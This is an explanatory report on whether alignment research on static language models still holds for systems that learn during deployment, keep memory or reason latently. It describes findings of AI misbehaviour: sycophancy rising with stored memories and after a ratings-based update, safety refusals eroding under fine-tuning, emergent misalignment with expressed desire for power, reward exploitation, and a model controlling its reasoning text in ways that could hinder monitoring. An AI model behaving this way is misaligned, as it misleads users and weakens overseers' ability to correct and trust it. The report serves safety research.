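# Continual learning, persistent memory and latent reasoning: how far alignment research on static models will carry over

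## What research on static models takes for granted

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and software agents on such models. Alignment research studies whether these systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to train them to do so. Interpretability research studies the computations inside them. Both fields have worked almost entirely with static models. A static model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after release, and the model keeps nothing between conversations and does its long reasoning in text. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), a paper on training a model while it works on a problem, notes that most AI systems remain static after deployment.

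That may change. Some products already store notes about their users between conversations, and researchers have built experimental models that update their own weights during use, or that reason in internal activations without writing the steps down. If such systems become common, the value of existing research will depend on its carry-over, which is how far findings and methods from static models still hold for systems that learn, remember or reason internally.

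### From weights to answers

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model for use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains ChatGPT by first training the base model on ideal answers that people or other models wrote. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer using a set of reward signals, and training shifts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Much of alignment training happens in post-training,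 so a model's refusal to help build a weapon and its skill at algebra depend on the same set of weights.

Deployment is the use of the finished model in a product. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers by producing one new token at a time. Each new token requires a forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers once. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. They differ with each input, but a static model uses the same weights for every user.

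A static model can use only what its weights encode and what is in its context window, which holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) compares a window of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book. A session is one conversation or task run, starting from an empty context. When the session ends, the model retains nothing from it.

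A forward pass has a set number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out before it must produce a token. Models get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer and reading them back. This text is called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such techniques with significant gains in capability during 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and science. Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and act on a computer. A model with its scaffold is called an agent.

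### What the two kinds of research try to find out

Alignment evaluations measure how a model behaves. In a refusal test, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. A behavioural audit covers a wider range of behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the company gives an "investigator" model about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, runs 2,300 sessions against the model under test, and has a separate judge model score the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. The investigator can rewind or restart a conversation only because the model returns to its earlier state each time.

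Interpretability researchers study a model's internals. They train probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. They also use circuit analysis to trace which internal components, and which connections between them, produce a behaviour. Studies of the chain of thought fall between behavioural research and interpretability, because they use readable text as evidence about computation that can't be observed directly. Their central quantity is faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. A related quantity is monitorability, how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

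Developers publish these results together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests with harmful requests, an automated behavioural audit, analyses of the models' internals, and a measurement of how far the models can control what appears in their chain of thought. Except where noted, all the evaluations come from the final snapshots. A snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in training.

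### Three assumptions

The behaviour of an AI system depends on its weights θ, its memory m (the information stored from earlier sessions) and its context c (the text it is currently processing). Let f(θ, m, c) be the probability of some behaviour, such as refusing or flattering. Memory usually acts through the context, because the scaffold inserts stored notes into the context window, but it has its own variable here because it persists between sessions. Let θ₀ be the weights at release and ∅ an empty memory. A typical alignment study estimates f(θ₀, ∅, c) for many short contexts c and uses the results to draw conclusions about the system that people will use. Those conclusions depend on three assumptions, which can fail separately.

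*Fixed weights.* Research on static models assumes that the deployed system keeps running at θ₀, the weights that were evaluated. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from a governance research group at the University of Oxford, gives the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before the evaluation, an evaluator's report describes the product. The assumption has never been strictly true over long periods. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, but each update was a new set of fixed weights that the company could test before release. Evidence from past use also depends on fixed weights. When Anthropic audited its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat reassured that they had already been in use for some time without major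 surprises, but a record of that kind applies only to the weights that were in use.

*No state carried between sessions.* The system must start each session with m = ∅, as it did in the test. This no longer describes current products. Knoche points out that ChatGPT and Claude now summarise past conversations into a user profile and insert it at the start of new ones, and that coding agents load files of notes. Testing is still usually done without such material. A similar gap exists for c. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) observes that alignment training mostly compares two text outputs for a single short input, usually without the scaffold through which a deployed agent acts. A study can therefore use the right weights and describe its method honestly, yet cover only a small part of the conditions in which the system operates.

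*Long reasoning in text.* Any reasoning too long for the network's layers must pass through written tokens. Researchers can rely on this even if the text is not a complete or candid account of the reasoning. The assumption fails for latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried in activations without passing through readable text. Researchers measure how much latent reasoning a system allows by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable step. The notation above cannot express this assumption, because two systems could have the same f, giving the same answers with the same probabilities, and still differ in how much of the reasoning an overseer can read.

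One design choice can break more than one assumption. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on agents that learn while in use, considers a memory bank of opaque data that an agent can read and write without producing tokens. Such an agent carries state between sessions. It can also use the bank as scratch paper for reasoning of any length, so its opaque serial depth is unbounded.

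### The last-mover advantage

Later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training, so the order matters. Developers of static models put safety work near the end. They filter the pre-training data, post-train the model to refuse harmful requests and be honest, test it, and release it. No training follows, so the weights that the safety team approved stay the same. Safety training and testing are the last things done to the model before it is used, and this position is the last-mover advantage.

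Testing before deployment has always been incomplete, because users choose the context afterwards and a clever prompt can bring out behaviour that the tests missed. In a static model, such a prompt works only within its session. With continual learning, meaning persistent updates to an AI system during deployment, events after testing can have a lasting effect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* examines what this means for several safety methods. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the pre-training data relies on the model's limited ability to absorb the missing material from a context window, whereas an agent that retains what it reads can acquire the material piece by piece. Similarly, if an agent learns from the scores a monitor gives its actions, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

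Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, doubts that developers could afford to repeat the safety work after every update so that it remains the last step. Alignment by reinforcement learning is a massive and expensive part of building a model, and current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Even if developers could afford the repetition, a system that learns from everything it encounters would also learn from the evaluations and might adapt to them. On the other hand, a system that can learn in deployment can also be corrected in deployment. The essay lists faster repair of observed failures among the possible benefits, but adds that learning methods that work well for capabilities may not work well for alignment.

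### A test for flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, is a convenient example because people have measured it under several of these conditions. Suppose a company tests an assistant in 1,000 separate conversations. In each one, a user presents a weak poem or a bad plan and asks for an opinion. The assistant flatters the user in 30 of them, so the estimated rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 4 per cent. The company concludes that the assistant will flatter users in roughly 3 per cent of such conversations next month.

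All 1,000 conversations began from the same weights and an empty memory, so they are independent samples and give a good estimate of the average of f(θ₀, ∅, c) over the test prompts. The calculation supports the claim about next month only if we also assume that next month's conversations will be drawn from the same distribution.

If the weights change from θ₀ to θ₁, the company's estimate of f(θ₀, ∅, c) remains correct, but it cannot be assumed to hold for f(θ₁, ∅, c). Testing θ₀ on a hundred thousand conversations would not fix this, because the problem is not sampling error. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked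 good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. The case shows that modest changes to training can affect sycophancy, but this was an ordinary developer's update, so it is not evidence of how fast a model would drift while learning from users. OpenAI was also able to test the update before release and to return to an earlier version, which might not be possible with a continually changing system. It began the rollback on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

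When the weights stay at θ₀ but the memory m fills, findings about f(θ₀, ∅, c) can fail to hold for f(θ₀, m, c), and researchers have measured this directly. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and asked models for advice on ten situations in which the user had behaved badly. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault on the user's part in 30 per cent of answers. Adding a memory profile distilled from a participant's conversations raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that some of the effect may come from the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer.

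*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) separated memory from context more sharply. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 simulated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken moral view, either in full or as extracts stored by Mem0, a commercial memory system. The model abandoned a correct answer for the user's view in 5.7 per cent of cases with the full conversation and in 41.2 per cent with the extracts. On science questions, the corresponding figures were 1.1 and 3.5 per cent. The researchers built the conversations around misconceptions, so the 41.2 per cent figure does not predict the rate in ordinary use. Still, a test with empty memory could not have predicted that stored extracts would have a large effect on moral questions and a small one on science questions.

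Memory and learning also change what counts as one observation. Over six months of use, an assistant passes through a sequence of states, each shaped by the conversations before it. The company's 1,000 tests all sample the first state. To estimate flattery in month six, the company would need many separate six-month histories. 1,000 conversations from a single history would provide far less information about other users than 1,000 from separate histories, because they share the same past.

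Finally, suppose weights and memory stay as they were, but the assistant's reasoning is latent instead of written out. The count of 30 in 1,000 still holds because it is a count of answers, but it becomes harder to explain. A careful tester also reads the chains of thought, partly to learn whether the assistant recognised the test and was frank only for that reason. If none of the 1,000 contains such a thought, the tester gains some confidence that the assistant will be equally frank with real users. But this assumes that reasoning missing from the text did not take place, and latent reasoning makes that assumption less reliable. The assumption is imperfect for present models too. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

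### Which results need which assumptions

The table below covers conclusions about deployed systems, because almost any measurement of a snapshot remains true of that snapshot. Every conclusion in the table depends at least partly on the weights staying fixed. Oxford AIGI notes that current circuit analysis methods describe a static system, and that no mature tools exist for following a mechanism through many updates. Chan lists activation probes among the methods that might still work, because developers can run them during deployment, but adds that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning. A probe run during deployment would still have to fit the model's weights as they change.

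| Kind of result | Fixed weights | No state carried between sessions | Long reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | Needed | Needed | Not needed to count refusals |
| Behavioural audits | Needed | Needed, also for restarting scenarios | Needed in part, where auditors read the reasoning |
| Probes | Needed, unless researchers refit the probe | Needed in part: stored notes may produce unfamiliar activations | Not needed in principle; the probe may need refitting |
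| Circuit analyses | Needed: the circuit is a structure in the weights | Needed in part: memory can change which circuits are active | Needed in part: written steps link one forward pass to the next |
| Chain-of-thought studies | Needed: training can change how text relates to computation | Needed in part: stored conclusions can replace written steps | Needed throughout |

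## What counts as continual learning, and where the changes are stored

Machine learning researchers traditionally used "continual learning" for the narrow problem of training a network on task B without losing its ability to do task A. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight learning methods, proposes a wider definition: increasing competence as the world changes. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), the essay sequence that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, uses a weaker condition, which is that the agent undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This definition is better for studying how far alignment research will carry over, because it also covers updates that are not improvements, such as a bad habit that an assistant picks up from its users.

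Models can be better or worse at continual learning. According to the sequence, an effective continual learner updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget what it could already do. Lacking persistence is different from forgetting. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh lacks persistence, whereas a model that loses its French while learning Dutch has kept the update but overwritten an old ability.

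### Hard cases

Suppose an agent works on one project for three weeks in a single session, with all its earlier attempts still in its context window. On Thursday it can avoid a mistake it made on Monday, although its weights have not changed and it has stored nothing outside the session. The sequence counts this as continual learning because a lesson only has to last as long as it is useful. It classes this as a weak form because the lesson disappears when the session ends.

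A notes file fits the definition more easily. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a text file named CLAUDE.md when it starts work. If the agent writes in that file that a project's tests need a running database, later sessions start with that knowledge. A person could also write the line by hand. According to the sequence, this can be continual learning too, but it is less effective because human effort is slow and limited.

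Sources disagree most about whether releasing a new model every few months counts as continual learning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, applies the term to updates that a provider makes centrally every few weeks or months. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* rejects this usage and treats training each monthly model on records of successful use as more of a company's ordinary training. For the question of whether alignment research carries over, such releases amount to a series of static models, like OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, provided that the developer tests each version before release. Testing is harder when updates are frequent, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its model's weights as often as every five hours.

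A final example is a company assistant that searches an index of internal documents. The index grows every day, so the assistant's answers change. The assistant is a continual learner under the definition if it adds records of its own past work to the index. If only staff add documents, it is more natural to say that its environment has changed. This distinction gives a tester little reassurance, because in both cases the assistant will read material that did not exist at the time of the test.

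### Five places to store an update

The sequence lists five parts of an agent that can receive persistent updates: weights, context, memory bank, scaffold and tools. The agent that discovered the database problem could keep the error message in its context window or write a note in its memory bank. It could also change its scaffold so that the database starts before every test run, or write a small program that starts the database and save it as a new tool. Its developer could train the weights on the session.

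Stored memories usually affect a model by being read into its context. Text in the context window is available to the model at every step, but a memory bank can hold an item for months without the agent reading it.

Changes to scaffolds and tools can have large effects. The sequence cites SICA, a coding agent that edits its own program in response to test scores, whose score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a benchmark of real software problems. But a badly built tool can make an agent permanently worse, and an agent with thousands of tools may struggle to choose the right one.

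### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model's weights on new material seems the natural way to store lasting knowledge, but it often destroys old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training moves each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on the current examples. The same weights also support many other abilities, and nothing in the new examples penalises damage to those.

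To measure forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. The model's score on those questions fell by 89 per cent when they trained all the weights and by 71 per cent when they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

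One remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. This takes more computation as past experience grows, and a modern model has already gone through many stages of training that would all need to be replayed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. Chan's conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* presents tests of a more hopeful idea, that a model able to infer its task from context may allow more targeted changes to its weights.

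Researchers measure forgetting by testing a system on every task after each stage of training. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after stage i, with K stages in all. Backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over the earlier tasks k, and a negative value means forgetting. The measure works for any kind of update, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used it to compare changes to weights with changes to text. One of its methods, GEPA, rewrites only the model's instructions. It raised performance on finance questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the next stage, on biology. Changes to text can therefore cause forgetting too, if an automatic editor replaces instructions that were useful for earlier tasks.

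### How the main methods work

*Sparse memory fine-tuning* is designed to limit forgetting by changing very few weights. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which holds the content. For each token, the layer finds the 32 keys that best match the current activations and combines their values. It does this four times in parallel.

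To teach the model something new, the researchers first count how often each slot is used in the new batch of text. They then compare this with 1,000 background batches of ordinary training text, because a slot that the model uses everywhere probably supports something general, such as grammar. Each slot i gets the score

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of uses in the new batch, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those in which slot i appears. A slot that appears in all 1,000 has a logarithm of zero, so it scores zero however often the new text uses it. For a slot that appears in none, the logarithm is about 6.9. The researchers train only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else. With this method, the score on general questions fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts at least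 as well.

That experiment used a small model with a memory layer built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added such layers to an existing model and also reported minimal forgetting, but that model was even smaller, at about half a billion weights.

*Cartridges* stores information as activations, without changing the weights. When a model reads a text, each attention layer (a layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens) computes a key and a value for every token. The model keeps these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it takes up 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

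Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced this cache with a much smaller one, whose keys and values they trained in advance while keeping the model frozen. The model first generated practice conversations, made up of questions and answers about sections of the document. The researchers then adjusted the small cache until the model's next-token probabilities on these conversations, with only that cache, were close to those it produced with the relevant section in its context. With the trained cache, the model performed as well as it did with the whole document in context, using 38.6 times less memory. A simpler recipe, which trained the cache to predict the document's own text, memorised the document perfectly but handled other questions badly. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) puts the usual compression at 10 to 100 times. These caches hold documents, but an agent could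 store records of its past sessions in the same way.

*Test-time training* changes weights while the model processes an input. In-place test-time training, one of the eight methods in the comparison, updates some weights using a training signal computed from the input itself. It resets them before the next input, so it does not count as continual learning. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps its changes. The system writes each incoming context into the weights and uses reinforcement learning to learn where in the network to make the update, rewarding acquisition of the new material and penalizing drift on the old. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the idea to memory blocks that update at different frequencies.

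*Text notes* are the simplest method, and products already use them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions. With a notepad, the model rewrites structured notes at each step, and the scaffold inserts them into the next prompt. Mem0, a commercial memory system, automatically extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant for each new step. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and revises it after each problem.

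### Legible, bounded, shared

The updates these methods make differ in three ways that matter to an overseer. An update is legible if a person can read it, like a note in a file, and inscrutable if not, like a changed weight. Bounded updates keep the system close to the version evaluators tested, while unbounded updates can move it arbitrarily far away. An update can also belong to one copy of an agent or be shared among many, as when several Claude Code agents work from the same CLAUDE.md. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats all three distinctions as matters of degree. It predicts that the worst risks will come from updates that are both inscrutable and unbounded, and describes sharing as a further danger.

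The placements below are approximate, and a developer could change some of them, for example by giving each customer a separate copy of the weights.

| Method | Legible? | Bounded? | Individual or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | No | Each update is small, but many updates can add up | Shared by all users of the weights |
| Cartridges | Partly: unreadable vectors, but made from a known text | Largely: fixed in size and removable | Either |
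| In-place test-time training | No | Yes: reset after each input | Individual |
| Self-consolidating models | No | Not by design, beyond the penalty for drift | Shared by all users of the weights |
| Text notes | Yes | Largely: the weights stay fixed and notes can be deleted | Either |
| Changes to scaffold or tools | Yes, for someone who reads code | Depends on how much the agent may rewrite | Either |

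Small updates can add up to a large change. In sparse memory fine-tuning, if each update changes 500 slots, 2,000 updates could in principle change every slot in the table. Even when changes are stored as readable notes, a person may understand a note perfectly and still not foresee how the model will act on it.

### How well current systems learn from experience

Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark to separate learning from general ability. It covers six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In each, a system works through a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with deliberately obscure table and column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that works out the naming scheme early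 should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. The normalised gain is the reward with experience minus the fresh-start reward, divided by the maximum reward minus the fresh-start reward. A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

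The best result was a gain of 25.4 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, which means keeping the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the same model gained 18.2 per cent. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 per cent and was the most expensive system in the test. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, but this did not clearly hold for every model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context were level, at 20.2 and 20.1 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without, though the margins of error overlap. The design also favours plain context, because sequences of a few dozen problems are short compared with months of use. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

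The benchmark did not test methods that update weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested such methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, and no method did best on every task. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row, only SDFT, which pulls a model towards its own earlier predictions while it learns, finished with every score at or above its starting level. SDFT did badly at absorbing facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better on changed facts but failed at predicting share prices from company filings, where the feedback is noisy. ACE, which did poorly on the other benchmark, raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on chains of three actions in a web application from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Rankings from one benchmark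 evidently do not transfer well to another.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measures learning within a single long session. Its 134 tasks range from scientific data analysis to formal proofs, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and receiving feedback. This is the long-context case, so what an agent learns on one task doesn't carry over to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, which rose from 39.0 after 2 hours to 51.3 after 12.

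Averaged over all tasks, scores closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β]

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half of it, and β sets the steepness. The fit is very close (R² = 0.998), but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The score also can never fall, because it is each agent's best so far.

A rising best score could also come from luck over many attempts. To check this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so the agent benefited from its accumulated experience. Expanding the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens also added 4.4 points at 12 hours, even though the agent could save files in both conditions.

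*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed, defined as the improvement over two hours, has doubled about every three months since September 2025. This estimate uses 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, to avoid counting prior knowledge as learning. But a more capable model may make better use of the same feedback because it is better at programming or mathematics, and similar first scores cannot rule that out.

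## What later weight updates do to alignment training

Of all the places where an agent can store what it learns, the weights pose the most direct problem for alignment research. The argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment training works by adjusting the same weights that later learning will adjust.
2. Nobody selects the data that a system meets in deployment with alignment in mind.
3. So the behaviour that evaluators observed before release need not persist.

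This conclusion leaves open how much the behaviour changes and whether a developer can easily prevent the change. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller and narrower set of data.

### Shared weights

Oxford AIGI notes that the weights that make a model safe are not separate from those that make it capable. But some weight changes may affect safety far more than others. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimated which changes to a model's LoRA matrices would most affect its answers to 500 safety examples. On average, about eight directions of change accounted for 90 per cent of the total estimated effect, whereas a random sample of training data showed no such concentration.

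If safety depends on so few directions, a developer could let the model learn in all the others. Let g be the gradient, which gives the direction in which new data push a layer's weights, and let the columns of V be the safety directions. Guo and colleagues replace g with

g′ = g − VVᵀg

which removes the part of the push that lies along V. In practice they relax this for layers that matter less to safety. Without some such device, nothing keeps the two kinds of learning apart.

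Safety training also appears to be shallow. Guo and colleagues cite work by Qi and others which found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. Training on thousands of harmless examples in which the answer starts the task immediately could therefore weaken refusals.

### Erosion by harmless data

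Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that one round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. More recent studies follow models through several rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 ordinary examples. After each task, they merged the changes into the model and sent it 240 harmful requests.

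Averaged over all six possible task orders, Mistral's rate of compliance with the harmful requests rose from 52.1 per cent before training to 68.7 per cent afterwards. Llama's rose from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent, and that of a third model, Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. Training on code alone, in three instalments, also raised compliance, by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, so the increase did not require varied tasks.

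Every sequence ended with a less safe model, but the size of the effect was hard to predict from the individual tasks. Science questions raised Llama's compliance to only 10.4 per cent when they came first, yet sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7 per cent on average. Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9 to 57.9 per cent during the last task of one sequence.

The models also refused fewer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. On a difficult set of these, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4 per cent before training to 12.3 per cent afterwards. This suggests that much of the erosion was a general loss of the tendency to refuse, which is less worrying than a new willingness to do harm, although a malicious user would benefit either way.

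Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science, one after another. Their safety score, which averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three subjects and to 24.9 after five. The absolute scores may be unreliable, because an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even with perfect scores on the other two tests, and that is high for a model of this kind. The order of training made a large difference to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, but Guo and colleagues got scores between 40.5 and 44.9 after the first three subjects, whichever order they used.

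### Repeating the alignment training

If new learning erodes alignment training, developers could keep repeating that training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might need to do this throughout deployment. It cites a protocol by Jackson and colleagues (2026) as a possible pattern. The model would receive a small amount of character training, which aims to instil stable values and dispositions, before each day's redeployment.

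Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a related idea by mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. Training minimised the sum

L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match

where L_task is the error on the new task and L_answers is the error in reproducing the supplied safe answers. L_match measures how far the model's raw scores for each possible next token have moved from those of the original model on the same examples. With β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns the safe answers. With β = 0 and α = 1, it learns only to go on behaving as it did before.

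On average over three task orders, teaching the safe answers cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1.0 per cent, far below its starting point, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 13.0 to 66.4 per cent. Matching the original model left both rates fairly close to their original values, at 46.7 per cent compliance and 18.1 per cent refusal. Neither method hindered learning of the new tasks much.

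Matching is the more useful result for carry-over. Evaluators tested the original model, so a method that keeps behaviour close to the original also keeps their findings roughly valid, including findings about the model's flaws. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) had already compared several methods of preserving safety during fine-tuning on single tasks. A version of this matching technique gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, even when a large share of the training data was harmful.

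Guo and colleagues got less encouraging results from mixing in safety data. Even when it made up 10 per cent of each subject's training set, their score fell to 64.8 after three subjects and 50.9 after five. This does not necessarily contradict the other study, because the score includes truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusal may do little to protect. With their own method, the score was 85.2 after three subjects and 81.6 after five. The method combines the gradient subtraction with a penalty for drift and a check after each subject, followed by brief remedial training if refusals have dropped by more than 5 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the subtraction. The score still fell by about two points per subject, and a system that learns for months would go through far more than five subjects.

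The largest of these tests comes from the information company Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) retrained all 397 billion weights of the open model Qwen3.5-397B in several stages. They first altered the model's values to fit a publicly written set of principles, then trained it on professional and general text from a curated collection of 200 billion tokens, and finally used preference training and reinforcement learning. On a test of resistance to adversarial requests, the original model scored 95.9 per cent, the version with altered values 78.8 per cent and the final model 93.4 per cent.

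The stage intended to improve the model's values thus seems to have done the most damage, and the later stages repaired most of it. It is unclear how serious the damage was, because a separate test of refusals, with the model's reasoning switched off, showed a drop of only 0.8 percentage points at that stage. Either way, heavy retraining need not destroy safety behaviour. But Chen and colleagues chose the data for every stage, built their principles into the rewards and measured forgetting throughout. They also left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because they had found that it changes behaviour aggressively and causes rapid forgetting. A model that learned from whatever its users did would have none of these protections by default.

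### Lessons that spread

Before release, a developer can remove a training environment that turns out to reward cheating, but an agent that keeps learning after release gets its incentives from its work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares such agents to employees, noting that people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The essay also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

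Oxford AIGI describes how a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction might come to refuse less often. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually pleases people. Over thousands of conversations, it gives in more often, including to users with bad intentions. The example is hypothetical, but the GPT-4o update that drew on thumbs-up ratings shows that training on user approval can change a model in unwanted ways.

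Training an agent in one area can also change its behaviour in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for power in answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

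In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models for it. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, since any fine-tuning can do some damage. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three other models did so in one run. The effect is therefore far from universal, but its link with size is a problem for developers who want their largest models to keep learning after deployment.

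Insecure code is unusual training data, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in a reward, without any harmful content in the data. An agent that learns from imperfect feedback could easily discover such exploits. Learning through text instead of weight updates offers only partial protection. A person can delete the text, but Afonin and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found that examples in the context window could produce misalignment at rates of 2 to 17 per cent in medicine and security, though never with insecure code.

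Schreiber and Goldstein are optimistic about prevention, because the misalignment appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, models had on average learned 93 per cent of what they would eventually learn about the task, so stopping there would sacrifice little of that learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues give some reason for doubt in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

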